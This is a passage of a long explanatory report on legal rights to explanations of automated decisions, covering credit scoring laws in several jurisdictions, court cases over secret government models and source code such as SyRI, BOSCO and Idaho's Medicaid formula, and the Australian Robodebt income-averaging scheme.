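SCHUFA introduced its new credit score on 17 March 2026. BBVA's bank guide *The new SCHUFA score* reports that SCHUFA reduced about 250 data points to twelve criteria, such as payment defaults. Consumers earn points on each criterion, for a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls the score the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and companies now see the same number.

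For many consumers this is not yet true. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all its corporate customers to have switched by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval. Until then, a company can still refuse a consumer based on a different score from the one she correctly calculated.

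The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. It chose particularly striking cases for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), so the report cannot show how common such complaints are. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but his score was 695. Another lost points because he regularly compared prices and changed providers. A third asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A customer who wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address was told to produce an official certificate that he would have to pay for.

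These people had different complaints. Some could not tell why their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, and got general replies when they asked. Customers can recalculate the new score, but that doesn't let them compare it with the old one. Others knew which criterion had lowered their score and thought it unreasonable. The man who kept changing providers understood the rule well enough to object that it was unfair, which he could hardly have done under the old system. In a sense, his complaint shows that the new score is working as intended.

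### New duties for lenders and credit bureaus

Since 20 November 2026, a new EU directive on consumer credit has given borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary. This right includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, with its logic and risks, and a chance to ask for a review. Borrowers therefore have less need to prove that a decision was solely automated, and a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve the result. The directive covers only credit, so an ordinary phone contract like CK's would normally fall outside it.

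Germany used the law implementing the directive to write new rules for scoring, § 37a of its data protection act. The text is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Anyone who produces scores for decisions about contracts must, on request, disclose:

- the personal data and criteria that went into the score
- the relative weight of the criteria that influenced it most
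- how much the score can be relied on to show
- the scores themselves and who received them.

The bureau must keep this information for a year. As § 37a is worded, the duty arises when the bureau produces the score, so a customer does not have to show that a company used it against him. A German in the position of the Austrian mail-order customer could therefore start by asking who had received his score.

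The new law also bans certain data from scores, including age, sex, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and addresses. It is unclear whether the ban on addresses covers how long someone has lived in one place, which matters to the customers who complained about moving house.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses entitlement to public benefits, evaluates creditworthiness or helps to examine visa applications. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

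Joan could not use Article 86 against her original refusal, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and rule-based automation does not. The Act would cover the language model, and probably the risk score too, because its developers estimated the weights from past claims. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions that an official makes with the help of AI.

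On a plain reading, people have had the right under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the starting date set by the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 later postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but those duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone.

An authority could dispute this by arguing that no listed system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, because Article 6, the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, is in Chapter III. The better answer seems to be that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and legislators could have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to. A second objection, based on Article 111, may be harder to answer. Under that article, the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use until their design changes significantly, and it gives public authorities until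 August 2030 to bring theirs into line. If courts apply this to Article 86 as well, the right to an explanation will cover few systems for now.

Even on the plain reading, people may not know that they can ask for an explanation. Article 26, which requires that people be told when a high-risk system is used to help make a decision about them, is in the postponed chapter. The same chapter requires developers to provide the instructions and logs that an authority might need to explain a result. For sixteen months, then, someone can have a right under the AI Act to an explanation of a system before the Act requires anyone to tell them it is being used.

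### Britain's looser rule, and a European proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions on any lawful basis, though tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. They must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

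If software alone refused Joan's claim, she would have these four safeguards. She could also still make an access request for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow Joan's rights without a new Act.

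The European Commission proposed a similar change to the GDPR in November 2025. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, it would list the situations in which organisations may take such decisions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Article 15 would still require organisations to provide meaningful information, but another part of the proposal would let them reject access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Someone in a dispute with a lender might therefore have to argue about their motives before getting an answer.

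PPC Land reported at the time that the proposal still needed legislative approval and could take years to put into effect. The proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof was still applying it in June 2026.

### American refusal letters

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out the details, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the refusal relied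 on a credit report, another statute requires the lender to name the bureau and disclose the credit score it used and the main factors behind that score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

These requirements apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but the reasons given can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against them. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

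The commentary also allows more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. For example, an applicant might score 15 points for length of residence and 40 for existing debts. If people who only just passed average 30 and 50, she is 15 points behind on residence and 10 behind on debts, so residence is the bigger problem. If all applicants average 32 and 65, she is 17 behind on residence and 25 behind on debts, so debts are the bigger problem. In a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method could determine which four appear in her letter. Either letter would be accurate, but she might take different steps depending on which one she received.

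The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars about lenders that use complex models. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying its model is too opaque. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the sample form is not enough if the real reason is something else. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history". Circulars are not binding law, and the bureau has since retreated from much of its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it is in the statute and in Regulation B, but lenders can less easily predict how strictly the regulator will interpret that duty.

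A lender's duty to give reasons begins when someone applies for credit. If a lender's website never shows someone its cheapest loan, she has not applied for that loan, so the lender does not have to give her a reason. Lenders also generally do not have to give a reason when they offer someone less than she asked for and she accepts. These laws cover only credit, so they do not apply when someone loses food stamps.

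### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. It covers software that makes an administrative decision or assists the official who does, even if the software only applies written rules. A decision signed by an official is therefore still covered if software helped make it. Before using a system, the department must complete an *impact assessment*, a structured review of the system's risks. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels, and higher levels carry more requirements for the department.

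Departments have to give people notice that software will take part in a decision and, afterwards, a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached it. The explanation should include the system's role, the criteria, the main factors and how to seek recourse. On paper, Joan would be better off under this directive than under any of the European laws, because it covers her refusal, her risk score and the language model, and she would not have to work out which of them had involved a human.

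The directive's weakness is its limited legal force and reach. It is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, not an Act of Parliament. It gives people no separate right to sue a department that ignores it, though they can still challenge an unreasonable decision in court. It does not bind lenders, provinces or cities, and it excludes national security systems. When it took effect, it also left out software that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. A Quebec statute requires private companies to give the main factors behind a decision on request, but only if the decision was exclusively automated.

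### What a signature changes

The laws differ most on decisions that software prepares and a person signs.

| Law | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | If a person signs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Companies and authorities | A solely automated decision with serious effects; under Article 15, also a request | It escapes if the person's part was meaningful, but a bureau's decisive score still counts |
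| EU consumer credit directive | Lenders | A credit check involving automated processing, and a request | Still covered |
| German § 37a | Those who produce scores for contracts | A request | Still covered |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Users of listed high-risk AI | A decision based on the system's output, and a request | Still covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Companies and authorities | A significant, solely automated decision | It escapes if the person's part was meaningful |
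| US credit law | Lenders | Refusal or other adverse action | Still covered |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Software makes or assists an administrative decision | Still covered |

Ordinary administrative law may still require reasons for a decision that one of these laws does not cover, as in the Danish cases that Olsen and colleagues discuss, but those reasons need not mention the software.

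*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that lawyers have long worried about the word "solely". European regulators' guidance requires the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the result, and does not accept a token gesture. That is a sensible test, but the person affected would struggle to apply it, because a letter with an official's name at the bottom looks the same whether the official spent an hour on the file or two seconds. A court might well have called the involvement of Colorado's eligibility workers meaningful, despite the errors they let through. To argue that an official's involvement in her own case was not meaningful, Joan would need to know how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. None of the laws in the table requires an authority to include those figures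 in her letter.

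## Court rulings on secret models and source code

An authority can leave much out of a decision letter, but if someone sues, it has to tell a judge what it is withholding and why. Lawsuits can therefore reveal facts that the people affected never saw, such as how many records went into a formula or how often officials had to correct its results. They also show how well the usual reasons for secrecy hold up under challenge. In most of the cases below, campaigners, journalists or large groups of claimants wanted to see the model or code that an authority used on everyone, whereas customers in the credit cases at the EU Court of Justice wanted to know about their own scores.

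### SyRI, a fraud model that the court never saw

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to pick out people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a different system. SyRI grew out of earlier attempts to compare government files. In a project that began in 2005, officials used water consumption data to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. SyRI got a legal basis in 2014.

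The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs for a SyRI project. A foundation working for the minister linked their files and replaced the names with codes. It could legally use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The foundation then ran the records through a risk model. Each indicator added points, with unusual ones adding more, and anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a potential hit. The foundation restored the names of the potential hits and sent their files to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved an investigation. The minister then sent "risk reports" on those selected to the bodies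 that had asked for the project.

Nobody had to tell people that their data was in the SyRI files. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a risk report about them, but they would have had to suspect that one existed. A report could stay in the register for two years. The government launched five projects after 2014 and confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

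Several civil rights groups and two authors sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The state refused to reveal the model, its indicators or the data it had used in any project, even to the judges, saying that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. It did tell the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and that it did not use deep learning, a black-box kind of machine learning.

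The judges ruled on 5 February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the law provides for this and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the purpose and the intrusion. The judges agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that it should be able to use new technology to do so. But they found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to strike a fair balance. The law did not specify which facts could justify suspicion or how the model worked, so a person could hardly defend herself against a risk report. Someone without a risk report could not find out whether the state had been right to process her data. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would treat people as suspicious because they were poor or had an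 immigrant background, and nobody outside could check whether it did. The analysts' review did not solve this, because their way of choosing cases was also secret. No independent body assessed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined.

The claimants argued that SyRI used deep learning. The judges said they could not tell, because the state had given them nothing they could verify. They assumed it did not at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. Their ruling did not depend on this question. A list of indicators with points and a cut-off is about as simple as a risk score can be, and most people could follow it if they saw it, so the obstacle in Burrell's terms was secrecy, not complexity.

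The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis but did not make the state disclose its risk models. The judges refused the claimants' request for the models from two projects, saying that a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests and that the state did not have to publish a model just because the law behind it was invalid. The people SyRI had flagged therefore learned that the system was unlawful, but not why it had flagged them.

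### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The state's argument that people would adjust their conduct is strongest for indicators that a fraudster can avoid while continuing the fraud. One of the few examples the government had given parliament was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. Someone with an undeclared car business who learned of this indicator could put the garages in a cousin's name.

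The state also gave the example of a person who receives social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. If she learns that officials compare the two claims, she might make her lies more consistent, but she might also drop the false claim, as the state wants, or correct an outdated record. The argument for secrecy is much weaker in this case, but the state applied it to the whole model.

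It also used the argument to justify more secrecy than the argument supports. Fraudsters learn nothing if a judge or an independent inspector examines the model in private. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to compensate. It did not say that governments must publish their fraud indicators. A new law could presumably keep some indicators secret if an outside body checked them, though a person whom the model flagged would have to trust that body's findings.

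The argument is weak when software decides who is eligible, because the law already states the conditions. Authorities that want to keep this kind of code secret need other reasons.

### Code that applies a public law

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details into a government program called BOSCO. The program returns a green or red flag, and the company must act on it. Spain's data protection agency decided in 2024 that this was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant with a red flag can complain to a consumer service, but BOSCO does not show her which condition she failed.

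In 2018 Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the specification and the test results but let it keep the code secret. Two courts agreed with the council. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property, and that attackers could study it for weaknesses and break into files on applicants' disabilities or on victims of gender-based violence.

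Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, overruled lower courts that had let the government withhold the source code of its BOSCO program (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). It accepted that the state held the copyright, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly so that creators can recover their investment, which matters much less when a government writes a program to carry out its own law. The court also rejected the security argument, because disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious, and if that justified a refusal, nobody could ever see public code. It added that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses early, and that Spain had itself published the code of its Covid tracing app. The judges held that the ministry's account of what BOSCO did was not enough, because without the code nobody could check in detail whether the program followed the law.

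Civio told the court that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and demanded from large families a form of consent that no regulation required. According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio made BOSCO's errors public in 2019, six years before it won the right to the code. An outsider can therefore find at least some faults without the code, but would need the code to be reasonably sure that there are no others.

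Italian judges had reached a similar view in disputes over software that assigned teachers to schools. In 2017 a court in Rome ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of its transfer program, because a description in ordinary Italian could not replace it. Two years later the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on a national hiring round from 2015. The program had sent some teachers to distant provinces and to a level of school they had not chosen, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The Council of State held that no one could understand how the program had allocated the posts, and that this alone made the procedure unlawful. In further rulings that December, it added that a company that supplies software for official decisions cannot claim confidentiality.

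The teachers could tell that something was wrong without seeing any code, because they could compare their posts with those of people ranked below them. Joan cannot make that comparison because she never sees other claimants' files.

The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg used software to decide applications for social assistance and refused a journalist's request for the software's source code. Anyone in Sweden can request an official document without giving a reason, so the dispute was over whether code counts as one. An administrative court of appeal ruled in 2020 that the code was open to the public. The case was only about access, so the judges did not consider whether the software had decided any applications wrongly.

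### What Idaho's formula revealed

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, provides the best evidence of what disclosure can reveal. Medicaid pays for about 3,600 of these adults to receive care at home or in the community. Every year an assessor visits each of them, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a program that sets a budget. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the program calculated one woman's budget. It started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and continued in this way through the rest of the form.

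People whose budgets the state cut in 2011 wanted to know where the dollar amounts came from. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers represented them, recalls that the state called the formula a trade secret. They sued, and within a few weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

The lawyers and their expert could then examine how the state had built the formula. Its analysts had started with 3,512 records. They threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong and many others with incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The software used the 733 that were left. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. One of its managers estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them. Before the state stopped letting people ask for a human review, reviewers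 raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People probably asked for a review mainly when their budget looked too low, so the error rate for all participants would have been lower.

In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process, and he ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly. No *individual explanation* would have revealed this problem. The state's notices already included a copy of the calculation, so a participant could have checked all the arithmetic and found it correct. Someone had to examine the data behind the whole system to discover that the amounts themselves were unreliable.

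The human part of the process was no easier to understand. If someone appealed, a manager could raise the budget only when the person's "health and safety" required it. No regulation defined this phrase, so she relied on her own judgment, and when she refused, the state did not tell the person why. Experts could eventually analyze the formula, but they could not have examined the manager's criteria because none were written down. The judge ordered the state to define the standard in writing.

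A similar argument about cheating came up in Idaho. Assessors there worked from a copyrighted booklet, which participants could look at but not copy or use at a hearing. Its publisher said copying would cost it money and lead to "teaching to the test", presumably meaning families would learn which answers brought a bigger budget. But a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the booklet, so the judge ordered the state to let participants use it in appeals. He thought the state could meet the publisher's concern by releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets a participant needed, under a confidentiality order.

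### Notices that most recipients could not read

Disclosure helped the participants' lawyers far more directly than the participants themselves. A service coordinator, whose job is to help participants arrange their care, testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice. The state's programme manager said she did not expect them to read it alone, and that they had guardians and support teams to help. But almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state generally paid nobody to work on these appeals. The judge therefore ordered the state, before confirming a cut, to find a competent person who would commit to helping the participant. The SyRI and BOSCO rulings contain no similar requirement, although some people affected by those systems must also have needed help.

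Requiring transparency also had a drawback in Idaho. The state agreed in a settlement to replace the formula and chose a new assessment from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that 20 other states use this assessment. The association refused to let participants see the user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding it from them even during appeals "defies logic". The association then stopped working with the state.

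Idaho had to replace its formula with a new assessment. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing its deadline, because it had put off introducing the assessment on its own authority. Thirteen years after the lawsuit began, the state was still using the old formula, although the settlement let people fall back on their earlier budgets if these were higher. In 2026 the legislature took back part of a pay rise for care providers. News From The States reported that some lawmakers said the rise had been meant partly for the new tool, which the state never introduced.

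The participants should not have had to accept a secret manual. But a court cannot make a private supplier keep doing business with a state, so an authority should settle what it may disclose before it signs the contract. Nobody in Idaho seems to have considered this, including the participants' lawyers, who were in the group that evaluated the new assessment.

### Who goes to court

| Case | Who asked | What the authority withheld | What the courts did | Errors |
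|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Civil rights groups, a union federation and two authors | Risk model, indicators and data used | Struck down the law but did not order disclosure | Nobody could check |
| BOSCO | A non-profit | Source code | Ordered access | The non-profit reported some before it won access |
| Italian teachers | Teachers and a union | Source code and the way the program allocated posts | Ordered access in one case and ruled the procedure unlawful in another | Teachers noticed them by comparing results |
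| Trelleborg | A journalist | Source code | Ordered access | The judges did not consider this |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Participants, with ACLU lawyers | Formula, assessment booklet and manual | Ordered disclosure and a better formula | Faulty data, no regular testing and inadequate budgets |

These cases cannot show how often authorities keep their models secret or how often secret code is wrong. A dispute reaches court only if someone suspects a problem and can pay for years of legal work. By 2016 the judge in Idaho had awarded the participants' lawyers more than $400,000 in fees, and Civio spent six years in litigation. People rarely sue over systems they have never heard of, or over errors that cost each of them little. Authorities that hand over their code on request also don't end up in court, so the cases probably make authorities look more secretive than they are.

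Most of the people who asked were also not ordinary claimants. The Hague court rejected the two individual authors' claims as inadmissible and ruled only on the organisations' claims. In Spain, the right to BOSCO's code belongs to Civio. The judges criticised the program for not giving applicants reasons but did not order the ministry to change this. They also suggested that the ministry could require Civio to keep the code confidential. Applicants might then hear Civio's conclusions without being able to check them. If Civio finds another faulty rule and the ministry corrects it, a family could get its discount without ever learning why BOSCO had refused it.

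## Robodebt: what people were told and what the inquiries found

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a programme in which Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010. Its central calculation was a simple division, but people who received the debt notices could not tell how the department had arrived at the amount, and the method turned out to be unlawful. No court ruled on the scheme until November 2019, more than four years after officials began using the method, so most of what we know about it comes from public inquiries.

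### How averaging created false debts

Employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker during the year and over what period. The department compared these figures with the earnings people had declared while on benefits. Where the two differed, it wrote to the person, telling them to go online. If the person did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and the department demanded repayment of anything above the new amount. This account comes from the final report of a royal commission, an inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the final report's overview.

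Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Suppose a claimant, Lee, earned A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Lee earned nothing while on benefits, declared no income and correctly received A$600 each fortnight.

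However, Lee's employer reported the whole financial year as the period of employment, as employers were allowed to do. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when Lee had no job.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
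| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$600 | A$600 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The department could also add a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the bill to A$5,720. If the employer had given the right dates, the software would have spread the pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

Something very similar happened to a woman known as Ms H, whose complaint appears in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017). (Centrelink is the department's benefits agency.) She left a job in November 2010, moved house and then claimed benefits. The tax office's record showed her working for that employer all year, and the department sent her a bill for A$5,874.53, which it eventually reduced to zero.

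People with irregular work were most at risk. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year does not match the academic year. Glenn notes that an employer might report a student who worked two weeks in each holiday as employed continuously from the first day of work to the last.

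### Who had to find the evidence

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Glenn's report gives enough detail to compare this earlier process with Robodebt fairly closely.

| | Manual reviews before July 2015 | Online system from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
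| Scale | About 20,000 cases a year | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who gathered the evidence | An officer, who asked the recipient for payslips and could then require the employer to supply payroll records | The recipient |
| What was enough to raise a debt | Fortnightly earnings, or an average if every other means had failed | An average of the tax office's figure, unless the recipient supplied something better |
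| What the first letter said | Where an officer needed payslips, it was a legal notice to produce them | Go online and "confirm" your income |

Under the manual process, a former recipient who ignored the legal notice risked up to 12 months in prison, but an officer had to establish what the person had earned before claiming that they owed money. Under Robodebt, the department presumed the debt and left the recipient to disprove it.

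That was often hard to do. The department was asking about jobs from as long as six years earlier, while its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Recipients could not compel employers to hand over records. The department could, but it had decided to stop doing so in these cases. Ms H's former employer had changed hands several times. An officer told her that without payslips and a certificate from the employer there was nothing she could do. The department already had the date she left, because Centrelink had confirmed it by phone with the business in December 2010.

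### What the letters left out

Before 20 January 2017, the first letter did not include the phone number of the helpline for these debts. It also did not say that people could ask for more time or get help from an officer, and it did not clearly explain that using the tax office's figure could increase the debt.

The word "confirm" caused particular trouble. Mr S, a casual security guard, had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no work. He saw online that the tax office had his annual pay right and confirmed it. Nobody had told him how the department would use the figure. The department averaged it and billed him A$3,777.43, which it later reduced to zero.

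The Royal Commission found that the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, so nobody could understand the calculation. Some people never got the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. They first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

The department deliberately left out the phone number because it wanted people to respond online. The savings it had promised depended on keeping officers out of the process. The Conversation reports that the department took advice from behavioural science experts on details as small as the colours of the letters. Nobody tested the online screens on recipients before the launch.

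Ms D, who described herself as reasonably well educated, had her payslips, her tax return and a diary of the hours she had worked, but she could not find out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She was told she owed A$2,203.24. She asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, received a text message at two the next morning upholding the decision. After she handed in her payslips and asked again, an expert in the department cut the debt to A$332.21. When she complained to the Ombudsman, she had corrected most of the error but still did not understand how the debt had arisen or why it had been reduced.

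Staff often could not explain the debts either. Mr J made three calls about a debt of A$92.28, one lasting 47 minutes. On the first call, a staff member told him that there seemed to be a mistake and that he did not need to do anything. Two days later he received a letter demanding payment. The department refused his claim for compensation but conceded that its officers' inability to explain the debt "indicates a knowledge gap".

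### How the Ombudsman came to call the debts accurate

Glenn criticised nearly all of this. He recommended that letters explain averaging, show the helpline number on the first page and tell people they could have more time. He also thought it unfair to expect people to find evidence from several years earlier. But he concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made the decision, and that the software could calculate a debt correctly if the person entered the right earnings.

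By that standard, Lee's debt of A$5,200 is accurate. The sum is correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but Lee did not. In his own appendix, Glenn wrote that the legal test is what a person earned in each fortnight. He also quoted the department's warning, in its guidelines, that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. He asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high. It had not, and he suggested that it test a large sample.

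Glenn also rejected the "error rate" of about 20% that critics and journalists were citing. This was the share of people who received a first letter and turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. He was right that it was not an error rate, since the department had only asked these people a question. But the figure did not show that the other 80% owed what they were told they owed, because that group would include Lee if Lee never opened the letter.

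The Royal Commission later established why Glenn's report did not address whether averaging was legal. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. During Glenn's investigation, officials first gave his office a newer opinion, which allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the process had changed since then. Glenn decided not to raise the question in his report. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

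### Two years of redrafting

In *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, the next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe (2019), checked what the department had done about Glenn's recommendations. It had put the helpline number on the first page, hired staff to answer calls and begun phoning people before it raised a debt. The first letter still did not properly explain averaging, and by then the department had sent more than a million of these letters. The department had tested several wordings on recipients and said it was worried that technical detail would confuse or scare them.

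By late 2018 the department was testing a flyer with a worked example, which Manthorpe's office had suggested. In the example, Susan earned A$3,300 over three fortnights while on benefits. If the department averages her pay, she has to repay A$1,015. If she reports her actual fortnightly earnings of A$2,000, A$800 and A$500, she has to repay A$995. Manthorpe thought the flyer would meet the recommendation, but a reader could reasonably conclude that finding old payslips would save A$20. Susan had earnings in all three fortnights, so averaging only moved pay between them. The large false debts came from cases like Lee's, in which averaging moved pay into fortnights when the person had earned nothing.

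The department had also written to 114,653 people to tell them that they could ask for a review of their debt, including any recovery fee. Of these, 4,857 got in touch and 707, or about 0.6% of those contacted, asked for a review. The letter did not say why the department had charged the fee, and it went by ordinary post or email, so some people may never have seen it. The low number of requests therefore does not show that the rest were satisfied.

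Manthorpe was somewhat reassured by a fall in the share of debts that the department later reduced. Up to April 2017, the department raised 139,613 debts and reduced 22,666, or 16%. From May 2017 to August 2018, it raised 211,347 and reduced 16,448, or 8%. Better screening of cases may explain part of the fall. But the department usually reduced a debt because the person had come forward with new information, and from February 2018 it was working through the cases of people who had not responded or finished the online process. If Lee paid the A$5,200 without challenging it, the debt would count as one that needed no correction.

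### The end of the scheme, and how many people it affected

Some recipients challenged the averaging method and won. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this without public attention because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. In 2018, a law firm's draft advice also said that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked the firm to finish it. Citron argues that correcting one fault helps every later claimant, but that depends on the authority wanting to correct it.

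Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. That November, the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect.

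Published counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The 381,000 figure includes only people who had paid something. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the commission's full report for a total of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The New Daily (2023) quotes the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, as saying there were 433,000 victims.

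None of these figures shows how many people owed nothing, because the government cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid. Some recipients had probably made mistakes in declaring their earnings, since their employers' pay fortnights often did not match Centrelink's. By January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

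### Why people did not understand

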